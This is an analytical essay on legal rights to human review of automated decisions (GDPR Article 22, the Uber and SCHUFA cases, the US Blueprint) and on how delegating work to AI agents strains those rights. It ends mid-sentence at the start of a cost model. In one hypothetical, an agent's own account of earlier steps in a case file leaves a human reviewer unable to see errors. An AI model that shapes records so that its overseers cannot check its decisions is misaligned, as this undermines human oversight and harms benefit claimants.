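# Whether the right to human review can survive widespread delegation to AI agents

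## What human-review rights promise and where they came from

A human-review right entitles someone to have a person make a decision that a machine would otherwise make, or reconsider one that a machine has made. Lawyers also call it the right to a human decision, or the right not to be subject to automated decision-making. Such rights appear in data protection laws, international treaties and government policy papers, and they cover decisions about credit, jobs, welfare benefits and much else. France enacted the first version in 1978. The best known today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

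A recent case under that article concerned Uber drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts when it flagged them for possible fraud or when their customer ratings fell too low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. A French civil-liberties association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted complaints from 171 drivers. The Dutch data protection authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had told them too little about the practice. The French regulator's notice, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the finding to a "complete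 absence of human intervention".

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Toby Sterling reported the company's side for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It says that temporary suspensions are usually brief and that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It also calls the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021.

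The dispute is partly about facts and partly about when a person must review a decision. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, as Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported. Letting drivers dispute a suspension brings in a human reviewer only afterwards, and only for drivers who complain. The grounds for suspension that Sterling lists include unnecessary detours to inflate the fare and trips accepted with no intention of completing them. Both require a judgment about intent, and a driver may have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road, that the trip data lacks. A reviewer who hears that explanation before the suspension can prevent a loss of income that restoring the account a week later would not undo.

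### Three forms of the right, and the staff behind them

*The right to human decision*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, distinguishes three main forms that lawmakers have given the right: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and to exclude machines from particular kinds of decision altogether.

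Under a right to contest, a machine decides first, and a person with the power to change the result reconsiders it on request. This form demands the least of an organisation, which needs reviewers only for the people who ask. Its weakness is the burden on the people affected, who have to know that a machine judged them, find out how to appeal, and live with the decision while they wait.

With an opt-out, the person chooses a human decision-maker or a human-run service before the machine has decided anything. Familiar small examples include phone lines that let callers dial zero for an operator, and the paper and phone routes that many benefit offices kept when they moved applications online. The organisation has to keep a second service running with trained staff, however few people use it.

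Under exclusion, a machine may not make the decision, whether or not anyone objects. Its main attraction is that it protects people who would never have complained, but it also takes away the choice of people who would have preferred a quick answer from the machine.

Real laws mix these forms, and it is often unclear which one a law contains. In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), the international lawyer Yuval Shany found that the content of the right is still in flux, with laws and treaties differing on which decisions they cover, how much human involvement they require, and whether the right works as a ban, an opt-out or an appeal.

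All of these rights depend on human fallback, meaning people and procedures ready to take over when an automated system fails, errs or is challenged. Unlike an individual's entitlement to review, fallback is an institutional capacity that has to exist before anyone needs it. The fullest official description is in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a policy paper from the Biden administration's White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its simplest example is a building manager who can open the door when the card reader breaks.

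The same document describes what happens without such a person. Colorado required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no ready human alternative, so many people without smartphones could not get benefits. In another of the White House examples, a hospital denied a patient pain relief because its software had confused her medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the explanation, but the doctors were afraid to override the system. Unlike Colorado, the hospital had plenty of people available, so hiring more doctors would not have fixed the problem.

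### The French law of 1978 and the European directive of 1995

The French law of 6 January 1978 is stricter in its treatment of courts than any rule that followed it. Under the second article of its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court decision that appraised human conduct could not have as its basis any automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision could not have such processing as its *sole* basis. Later summaries tend to lose this distinction. For instance, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the rule for courts as a bar on resting "solely" on automated processing, but that word belongs only to the rule for administrators and private bodies.

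Article 3 of the same law added an early right to contest automated processing. Anyone could learn and challenge the data and reasoning used in the processing when its results were invoked against them. The law also created the CNIL, the regulator that received the Uber drivers' complaints more than forty years later.

Few countries copied the idea at first. Lee Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, counted less than a handful before 1995, among them Portugal and Spain. That year the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive, and Article 15 required every member state to grant people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right covered decisions that produced legal effects or significantly affected the person, and that were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as work performance, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

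According to Bygrave's account of the drafting, the European Commission, which proposed the law, feared in 1990 that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" alone and so deprive them of any influence over the outcome. By 1992 it also worried that human decision-makers might give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate their responsibility. Researchers now call this tendency automation bias. If people defer to machines in this way, adding a person to the process does not by itself restore human judgment.

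Under the Commission's scheme for credit, a lender could approve loans on an automatic score alone. If the score was negative, the lender had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by withholding its final answer until it had carried out a "flesh and blood" study of the case. This limits human work to refusals, but as Bygrave pointed out, the machine will sometimes approve a loan on worse terms than the applicant deserved. An applicant who is satisfied with the approval has no reason to ask for a second look.

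Article 15 proved fragile because it applied only when four conditions, several of them vague, were all met. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards that current practice could easily topple. Member states could implement it as a prohibition, as Belgium did, or merely as a right that individuals had to exercise. Norway's own law, which followed the same model, took the second approach. On Bygrave's reading, even a successful objection obliged the organisation only to review critically the criteria behind the decision, not to change them.

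### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), replaced the directive and kept its rule in Article 22. The article's four paragraphs set out the conditions that trigger the rule, the exceptions to it, and the safeguards that apply when an exception does.

The right applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it produces legal effects for the person or affects him or her "similarly significantly". The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

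The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what counts as a "decision" under Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused OQ a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself a decision, so Article 22 could still apply to SCHUFA.

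The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank that made the decision could not explain a score it had not calculated. An industry could have made the article ineffective by splitting scoring and decision-making between two firms.

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organisation can also avoid it by putting a person into the process. Whether this helps the affected person depends on what the reviewer does. European data protection authorities therefore require meaningful involvement, "not a token review" (a phrase Rijo quotes from their guidelines). A review is token if the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome.

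When all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The CJEU called this a "prohibition in principle" that individuals don't need to invoke. Its ruling settled, at least for the EU, an ambiguity dating from 1995. The words "shall have the right not to be subject to" naturally suggest a right that a person must claim, and Shany, writing in the same week as the judgment, still described the article as an opt-out with exceptions. The court's reading is better for the Uber drivers because it also protects those who have never heard of Article 22.

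There are three exceptions. An organisation may decide by machine alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Much of commerce relies on contracts, so the first exception could cover many decisions unless courts read "necessary" strictly.

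For decisions based on contract or consent, the third paragraph requires the organisation at least to let the person have a human at the organisation step in, put their case, and challenge the outcome. The paragraph does not mention decisions authorised by law, which could have left people with the least protection against the state. In the SCHUFA judgment, the court closed most of that gap by reading the preamble into the article, so a national law that authorises automated decisions must include the same three rights. Under the fourth paragraph, these decisions may use sensitive data such as health, ethnicity or political opinion only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and with safeguards in either case. Other articles require the organisation to disclose that it decides by machine and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

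So Article 22 excludes automated decisions by default but, once an exception applies, gives people a right to contest them. A true opt-out is mostly missing. People can refuse consent, but when the exception rests on a contract or a statute, they cannot demand a human before the automated decision is made. If Uber had been able to justify its suspensions as necessary to its contracts, it would still have owed every suspended driver a person to talk to, but only after the suspension.

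The article remains in force in the EU, where governments agreed on a position on simplifying data protection rules in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The United Kingdom has already replaced its version with more permissive rules.

### The American Blueprint

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. The closest federal equivalent was the Blueprint's fifth principle, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback". The Blueprint's legal disclaimer describes it as a "non-binding" white paper that is not government policy and creates no right enforceable in court. The Blueprint is still useful because it gives operational detail that Article 22 lacks.

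Under the principle in the White House paper, people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". Appropriateness depends on reasonable expectations in the context, with attention to accessibility and to especially harmful impacts, which leaves agencies and companies a lot of discretion. The promise of human fallback does not have that qualification. When a system fails, makes an error or produces a result that someone wants to contest, the person should have "timely" human consideration and remedy. What counts as timely varies with the system. For voting, health care, building access and anything that can withhold wages, it means help immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. By that standard, a driver suspended without warning should not have to wait in a queue for human help.

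The drafters wanted brief, easy-to-find notices and a human alternative that is not unreasonably burdensome compared with the automated route. They also wanted organisations to test the human route with users who have trouble with the automated one, because they are the most likely to need it, and to provide more staff where the stakes are higher.

The training provisions cover everyone who administers a system, interacts with it or interprets its outputs. These people should learn what the outputs mean and how to resist automation bias, with regular refresher training. The escalation provisions are the most concrete. If the reviewer overrules the machine, the new decision must take effect throughout the system, and the organisation must undo the consequences of the old one and take steps to prevent a repeat. Otherwise, an error corrected in one department of a large organisation could reappear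 in another.

They also asked for public figures on how many people request a human, their average and longest waits, and who chooses the human alternative. If American agencies and companies had routinely published these figures, it would be much easier to tell whether these rights work.

*The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the supporters of human-review rights, and reports that supporting governments have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. But it counts guidelines as well as statutes, and the American document it includes disclaims any legal effect.

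### What changes when organisations delegate to AI agents

Most of these texts are written for a machine that produces one result about one person, such as a credit score, a fraud flag, or a ranking of job applicants. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps and takes actions with little human direction. Delegating to an agent means handing over a task and the choices that come up along the way.

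Suppose a benefits office gives an agent its open claims. For one claim, the agent might read the file, decide that a payslip is missing, write to the claimant, set a ten-day deadline, treat a blurred photograph as no reply, mark the claimant as uncooperative and stop the payment. Only the last step plainly meets the three conditions of Article 22. Yet the agent had already determined the outcome, perhaps when it chose ten days instead of thirty or rejected the photograph. A reviewer who sees only the final step will find it correct according to the file, because the agent wrote the file's account of the earlier steps.

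The SCHUFA judgment helps somewhat, because it treats an earlier step as a decision when a later step draws strongly on it. But the case involved one score, one agency and an almost automatic refusal. The same test would be much harder to apply to dozens of small choices, none of them decisive alone.

Bygrave asked in 2000 whether an "intelligent agent" that adjusts a web advertisement to a visitor's browsing history makes a decision about that visitor. He thought the stronger arguments suggested that it does, partly because whoever programmed the software could count as the decision-maker. In a footnote he accepted that future agents might become so autonomous that their behaviour would be hard to link to any particular human, but he expected that the law could probably still find someone to hold responsible. He may well be right about liability, but human-review rights promise that a person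 has looked at the decision, which holding someone responsible afterwards does not ensure.

An agent can also work through a year's backlog in an afternoon, so it can apply a mistaken rule to thousands of people before the first complaint arrives.

People affected by these decisions can use agents too. A driver's agent could draft and file an appeal within seconds of a suspension, for almost nothing, and do the same for every low rating and disputed fare. The company's agent could answer just as quickly. The appeal procedure would then handle more appeals than ever, possibly without a human reading anything on either side. Consent also becomes uncertain, because Article 22 accepts a person's explicit consent but does not address an agent that clicks "agree" on the person's behalf.

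Any right to human review now faces three pressures, and the first is AI capability. The White House paper concedes that a human alternative "will not always have the right answer" and defends it as a check on automated systems. That defence is easy to make while the machine makes more mistakes than the reviewer. Once the machine is more accurate, a reviewer who changes its decisions may do more harm than good, unless he or she can identify the cases it got wrong.

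The second is volume. If Uber's figure of 126 drivers is right, one employee could have reviewed every case before deactivation by handling about one every two working days, so the expense hardly seems an obstacle. The burden would be much greater for an institution whose agents make millions of consequential decisions and whose customers' agents contest a large share of them.

The third pressure, relative cost, would grow even if the number of decisions stayed the same. As the price of a machine's decision falls, the human reviewer becomes the most expensive part of the process, and every budget round gives managers a reason to cut the reviewer's time or make the reviewer harder to reach. Under the Blueprint's test, a fair alternative should not be unreasonably burdensome compared with the automated route, and that test becomes harder to pass as the automated route gets faster.

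## Arguments for requiring a human when a machine may decide better

In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. The human decision-makers who replaced the tool found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) lists the episode among the signs of public unease about machine decisions. The example is awkward for defenders of human-review rights because the community that wanted humans to decide also had to live with the defective pipes that humans missed.

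Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision by the state and concluded that none supports a general right. Shany thinks the right is well on its way to recognition as a universal human right. They disagree partly about how accurate machines are, but more about what a person is supposed to add besides accuracy.

### Nine roles for a human in the loop

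*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers rarely specify what they want the person to do. It describes a mistake called the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker in the trap notices a weakness in the machine and adds a person who is strong in that area, assuming their strengths will combine. But automation changes the person's job, often from deciding to monitoring, and people are bad at staying vigilant for long.

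The table lists nine roles that a person in the loop can serve, and its last column covers what happens to each role once the machine is more accurate than the person.

| Role | What the person is there to do | If the machine is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, adjust a general result to individual circumstances, counteract bias | Weakens, except where the person has information the machine lacks |
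| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Remains, since accurate systems also break down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision acceptable and open to challenge | Depends on whether people accept a machine's reasons |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Remains |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Remains |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Unaffected, because the person's performance never mattered |
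| Friction | Slow down the system or its adoption | Remains, but the delay costs more |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Unaffected |
| Interface | Help people use the system and understand its results | Weakens as machines become easier to talk to |

A human role can still serve its purpose when a machine decides better, but that does not make the role worth having. The stand-in role survives because the person in it was never expected to improve anything. Crootof and colleagues also warn that people disguise some roles as others, and that professionals who want to keep their jobs will usually say they are there to correct errors.

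The person's role determines what powers they need. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while explaining a decision only requires understanding how the machine reached it. Under a right to contest, the reviewer needs both that understanding and the power to change the result.

### Fewer errors

Michigan's unemployment agency provides the easiest case for human review. Without human involvement, its MIDAS system flagged claimants for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93 percent of the system's fraud findings were wrong. When a person reviewed the finding, the error rate was 44 percent, which is still very high but less than half as high. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person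 in every fraud determination.

MIDAS was a very bad system, though, so its record is weak evidence about what a reviewer would add to a good one. Huq argues that on prediction tasks that either a person or a machine could do, the machine will often wrongly flag fewer people and wrongly clear fewer. He cites a study estimating that machine-led decisions at arraignment could cut the share of released domestic-violence defendants who reoffend from 20 to 10 percent. He also points out that American constitutional law requires a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low over all cases, not a correct decision in each one. By that standard, a more accurate machine is an improvement.

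A reviewer who can overrule the machine will remove some errors and add others. Huq's main example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made them advisory, and sentences then varied more from judge to judge. By one estimate, the choice of judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. He also cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions worse by overriding them.

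The sentencing example is less decisive than it looks, because disparity does not necessarily mean error. If the guidelines were too harsh, judges who departed from them could have come closer to a just sentence on average, even while disagreeing with one another. Huq accepts in a footnote that disparities alone do not show that an arrangement is flawed, but he finds the growth in racial disparities reported by some studies hard to defend.

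A narrower right would give review only to people the machine had refused. Huq tests it on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq objects that people whose refusals were correct (he calls them the "Elizabeth Taylors") will also appeal, and that wealth, education and class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. The reviewer has no easy way to tell the two groups apart. Wrongly reversing a refusal also harms people, such as someone attacked by a released defendant or a needy applicant who misses out on a benefit.

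Whether this objection succeeds depends on what share of appeals are justified. Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and a human reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrong refusals but also overturns 10 percent of the correct ones. Reviewing every refusal would fix 40 errors and create 95, raising the total from 50 to 105. But if only 100 people appeal, 30 of whom were wrongly refused, the reviewer would fix 24 errors and create 7, lowering the total to 33.

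In general, if *p* is the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, *c* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one and *f* the chance that he or she overturns a correct one, review reduces the number of errors when

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

With the figures above, review helps as long as more than about 11 percent of the appealed decisions are wrong. So a machine can be more accurate than the reviewer overall but less accurate on the appealed cases. The argument from accuracy therefore still holds for such a machine if people mostly appeal when they have good reason to. It would fail if everyone had an AI agent that appealed every refusal automatically, because the error rate among appeals would then be no higher than among refusals as a whole.

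### Dignity

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two arguments from dignity. The stronger is that a human decision is more humane simply because a human makes it. The weaker is that the human decision-maker protects dignity by doing something useful, such as taking account of the affected person's circumstances or letting them contest the result. They connect the weaker argument with work that Margot Kaminski, one of Crootof's co-authors, did with Jennifer Urban on the right to contest decisions made by AI.

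The stronger argument for requiring a human would hold even if machines made no errors. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, bases it on the nature of AI systems, which in his view cannot feel empathy or relate to anyone personally, and treat a person as a collection of data points. He suggests the same concern could justify a right to human contact in medical and psychological treatment, education, child rearing, and the care of old or disabled people, at least where those affected object to dealing only with an AI.

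Huq doubts that people feel more respected by a human official. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger judges you in a few minutes, perhaps dislikes you, and discusses your failings in public, which you avoid when a machine decides. He mentions users of the therapy chatbot Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He also expects that what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation, and wonders whether the wish for a human is much more than "an aesthetic preference".

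Huq is right that human involvement does not guarantee respect. In a case he uses for a different purpose, the German Constitutional Court in 2006 struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked aircraft. A human official would have given the order, but the court held that shooting down the aircraft would treat the people on board as objects.

Even if the preference for a human is a product of custom, that does not seem to be reason enough to dismiss it. Most people would want a person, not an automated message, to tell them that a relative had died. That wish is also a product of custom, and hospitals are right to respect it. A better objection to the argument from dignity is that people differ. Some benefit claimants want a human and others would much rather avoid one, so the argument supports a right to opt out of machine decisions much better than it supports excluding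 machines altogether.

### Being heard and given reasons

A person affected by a decision often knows something that is not in the file. Kaminski and Urban note that American courts commonly justify hearings on this ground, as a way to reduce mistakes. Huq replies that many laws make the extra information irrelevant. If a benefit depends only on income and household size, an applicant's account of a difficult year cannot change the answer, no matter who hears it. Huq's point holds for new kinds of facts, but Catherine Taylor only needed to correct her record, and even the most rigid rule gives the wrong answer when it is applied to the wrong facts.

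It is less clear that a human has to receive the correction. Huq was writing about software that computed a score from fixed inputs and could not read a letter of complaint. Current AI agents can read the letter, ask for the missing document and change the result. The case for human hearings as a way to collect facts therefore depends heavily on a limitation of machines that is disappearing.

The case for human reasons holds up better. Huq replies that governments often give no reasons, for instance when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He also argues that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they chose the training data and the outcome to predict. But those choices justify a general policy and don't explain why the office rejected a particular claimant's payslip, which she needs to know to challenge the rejection.

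Reasons also affect the person who gives them. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that the duty to give reasons restrains human officials because they care about their reputations, want their colleagues' approval and fear trouble if someone reviews their work. An AI can write a fluent explanation without any of these pressures. Even if a machine has no grudges or ambitions to restrain, the organisation that runs it has its own interests, and somebody there should have to explain how they shaped the outcome.

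People seem to care who decides, though perhaps less than defenders of the right assume. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people judged decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more whether the organisation had collected the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it. This is a reason not to use a human to improve appearances, because a reviewer can make a decision look more legitimate while giving reasons that have little to do with how the machine reached it.

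### Discretion in unusual cases

General rules sometimes produce bad results in cases nobody foresaw. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, software that estimates the risk of a treatment assumes the hospital can give a blood transfusion if necessary. The assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can correct for the error.

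This takes two abilities: noticing that the case is unusual and deciding what to do about it. Machines may overtake people at noticing, and a machine that has read the whole medical record might catch the patient's religion more reliably than a tired doctor. One proposal, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls underdeveloped, is to have the AI pass its low-confidence cases to a person who can consider other kinds of information. But a system that has missed the unusual fact will often be confident, so these referrals cannot entirely replace appeals by the people affected.

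Whether to depart from a rule is partly a question of who has the authority to decide. An official who waives a deadline for a claimant in hospital is choosing compassion over consistency. Past cases can't show whether that choice is correct, so it means little to say that a machine would decide more accurately.

Huq largely agrees about such choices. He argues that nobody has a *right* to mercy, because mercy is by definition something an official may refuse. But he also excludes decisions with ethical or other normative components from machine decision-making, and he admits that many questions in civil and criminal courts have them, so his case against human decisions is considerably narrower than it first appears. He presents the exclusion as a technical limit that will last for the foreseeable future. A defender of human judgment could argue that it should stay even if machines came to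 reason well about ethics, because such decisions belong to people who answer to the public.

In the humanitarian aid system described in *AllotNet* (2026), the machine ranks applicants and builds a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". A person sets the weight of each consideration, can veto results, and makes the final decision. The paper does not claim that this oversight is a guarantee, but the arrangement puts people in charge of the value choices and of the decisions that can deprive someone of aid.

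### Someone to hold responsible

Even an accurate machine makes mistakes, and a person harmed by a mistake needs someone to answer for it. Shany worries that responsibility will become harder to assign as AI systems pass through long chains of developers and suppliers and behave in ways that none of them predicted. If a victim cannot identify a responsible human, the right to an effective remedy for human-rights violations weakens.

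Putting a reviewer in the process can make this worse. Crootof and colleagues think it is fair to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the person is a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for a decision they could not affect. In 2017 the US destroyer John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had made it easy to transfer steering control by accident, and the notice showing which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to spot the mistake. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

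Someone still needs to be responsible for decisions even when a machine makes them better than a human would, but this does not obviously require a human to review individual cases. A law could make the organisation pay for every wrongful refusal, however careful it had been, and claimants could then sue the organisation even if no human had reviewed their case.

A different argument does require a human to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) hold that people who judge others should be open to judgment too. Unlike a machine, a judge who sends someone to prison could in principle go to prison. Crootof and colleagues cite the article in arguing that there could be good reasons to keep a human judge in sentencing even if an algorithm became better at predicting who will reoffend, a condition they call "an immense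 if". Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, likewise proposes a specific right for trials.

This argument is strongest for judges and juries, who live under the laws they apply. It is weaker when a driver's appeal goes to a contractor in another country who has never driven for the company and never will. Most reviewers employed by companies and benefit offices are probably more like the contractor than the judge.

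### Limits on concentrated power

Machine learning needs large amounts of data and computing power, so governments and large companies gain the most from it. Huq takes seriously the danger that they will use it to shape political preferences or to regulate people's lives more intrusively. A duty to involve humans would make each use of such power slower and more expensive. In his example, a government might carry out fewer armed drone strikes if a human had to take part in each one.

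Greater accuracy does not relieve this worry, because a more accurate machine is more useful to whoever chooses its goals. If the goal is to find every protester who attended a banned march, most people would prefer a less accurate machine. Human staff can also refuse to cooperate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* cites research by Pruss showing that people sometimes decline to use the automated tools their institutions give them. An institution that delegates its work to AI agents loses staff who could refuse, which is one of the concerns behind the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

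Huq replies that an individual right is the wrong tool because it depends on scattered people, who may be vulnerable to the same institution in several other ways, each deciding to use it. He cites half a century of American experience with the rights of criminal defendants, in which the state found other ways to get what it wanted. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly or share out the gains from the technology. He seems right about the limits of appeals. A thousand successful appeals against a surveillance programme could leave it running and teach its operators about its errors. But his argument does not count against rules that ban a use of AI or require human staff whether or not anyone complains.

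### A right to a better decision, by human or machine

Huq proposes to replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The machine must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning of calibration, under which a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the people it rates at 20 percent risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. People could enforce the right in court. Regulators or auditors would check the source code and test how the system behaves in use, and a fix would benefit everyone, including people who never complained. Huq would not use machines where the data are inadequate or where nothing measurable captures what matters, as critics say of software that rates teachers.

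This would have helped Michigan's claimants far more than reviewing MIDAS's findings one by one, but it has two gaps. One is that somebody must choose which kind of equality the machine should satisfy, because, as Huq explains, the usual measures of error cannot all be equal across social groups at once. By his own account, that is an ethical choice that a machine should not make.

The other gap concerns people about whom a good machine makes the wrong decision. Huq says that a mistake is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, and compares such mistakes with wrongful convictions, since the standard of proof in criminal trials accepts that some innocent people will be convicted. But those people can appeal, and there is no obvious reason why people wrongly judged by a machine should not also be able to challenge the decision.

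In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reads Huq as defending a right to whichever decision is better, human or machine. Coglianese thinks the choice between them should depend on which decides better, except in one-of-a-kind circumstances and fundamental value choices. He expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He notes that some claimants now wait years for a human ruling. He also cites eBay's automated system for resolving disputes, whose users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. That comparison is weak evidence, because frequent traders are more likely both to have disputes and to come back.

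Orly Lobel of the University of San Diego goes furthest in *Automation Rights* (2024), proposing a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. In some circumstances the law would forbid human intervention. She would compare humans and machines on six points: results, scale and access, opacity, how easily one can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. She thinks lawmakers now tend to look only at the machine's side of each comparison, and so fail to count the familiar risks of human decisions.

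Her best precedent is aviation, where aircraft may fly as little as a thousand feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. She also praises California's governor for vetoing bills that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks. In public administration, she endorses Colleen Chien's proposal to clear eligible criminal records automatically, so that nobody has to apply. This last example challenges defenders of human review, because the human procedure keeps people from getting what the law already entitles them to.

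Everyone agrees, though, on what success means when the task is keeping an aircraft at the right altitude. Lobel's first comparison measures performance against "desired outcomes", but the parties to a child custody or parole dispute disagree about which outcome is desirable. She also opposes a general right to know that an AI made a decision, since disclosure may provoke irrational distrust. Without that knowledge, people would have difficulty using a right to contest a machine's decision, even when the machine had made a mistake.

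Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, finds that new human rights have usually gained recognition through moral claims, an analysis of the problem and its costs, and broad political support. The right to a human decision fits much of this pattern. The moral claims for it include objections to arbitrariness, discrimination, lack of accountability, exclusion from the process, and the replacement of people by their "data shadows". As a human right, it would belong to everyone, and states would have to protect it against companies as well as against their own agencies. But Shany calls his criteria mostly descriptive. They can show that the proposed right resembles others that succeeded, which does not answer Huq's argument that it would lead to more mistakes.

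In his 2025 paper, Shany also recognises that people might invoke the right to the highest attainable standard of health, or the right to benefit from scientific progress, to demand an AI that performs better than a doctor. An opt-out can accommodate both this claim and the claim to a human decision when the person choosing bears the consequences. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and a patient may be entitled to make that choice. The choice is much harder to defend when others bear the consequences, as when a defendant picks a judge who is worse than the machine at predicting violence.

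### When the reviewer uses an AI

All these positions assume that one can tell a human decision from a machine decision. *The right to human decision* objects that the distinction is not always clear and that hybrid human-AI decision-makers will blur it further. Even without hybrids, no machine decision is free of human involvement because, as Huq observes, people choose every system's goals and data. He concludes that the right makes sense only as a demand about timing, with a person stepping in after the machine has classified someone.

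If the reviewer also uses an AI, stepping in after the machine's decision isn't enough to show that the review was human. Suppose an AI agent refuses a woman housing support and she appeals. The reviewer opens her case in an AI program that summarises the 200-page file, lists her arguments and drafts a letter upholding the refusal. The reviewer reads the summary, changes two sentences and signs. The reviewer intervened after the machine's decision and had full authority to reverse it.

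Yet this review lacks most of what a human was supposed to provide. If the summary left out the bank letter that proves her case, the reviewer could not have noticed. If the same AI model also made the original decision, it may well have overlooked the letter both times. Nobody considered her own account. The reviewer cannot give reasons beyond those in the draft, but will take the blame if the decision is wrong. If reviewers sign such drafts almost every time, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the draft is itself the decision.

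Now suppose the reviewer reads her appeal and the documents she relies on, and reaches a provisional view, before opening the AI's analysis. *Beyond AI advice (2026)* explains that the order matters because a person who sees the AI's advice first has to sort good advice from bad. The paper favours the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the case independently and a human breaks the tie if they disagree. In tests on six datasets, *The hybrid confirmation tree (2026)* found that the method improved on human-only strategies and cost less.

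An appeal differs from that set-up because the reviewer must eventually examine the machine's original reasons to answer the claimant's objections to them, so the two judgments cannot stay separate to the end. But the reviewer can form a view first. The AI might then point out a document the reviewer had missed, and the result could be better than either would have reached alone. It would still be a human decision in the ways that matter to the claimant, because a person would have considered her account and could defend the outcome.

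The hybrid objection therefore defeats a right that requires only that a human be involved. A workable right would have to specify what the reviewer must do personally, such as reading the claimant's own words, reaching a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, and explaining the result without relying on the AI's draft. These steps take time, and saving time is usually the reason for giving the reviewer an AI.

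## What human review costs as automated decisions multiply

A reviewer who takes all of these steps personally might need half an hour per case. A simple model shows how this time adds up in a large institution. Its numbers are illustrative unless a source is named.

Suppose an institution makes 10 million automated decisions a year. The number of reviewers it needs is

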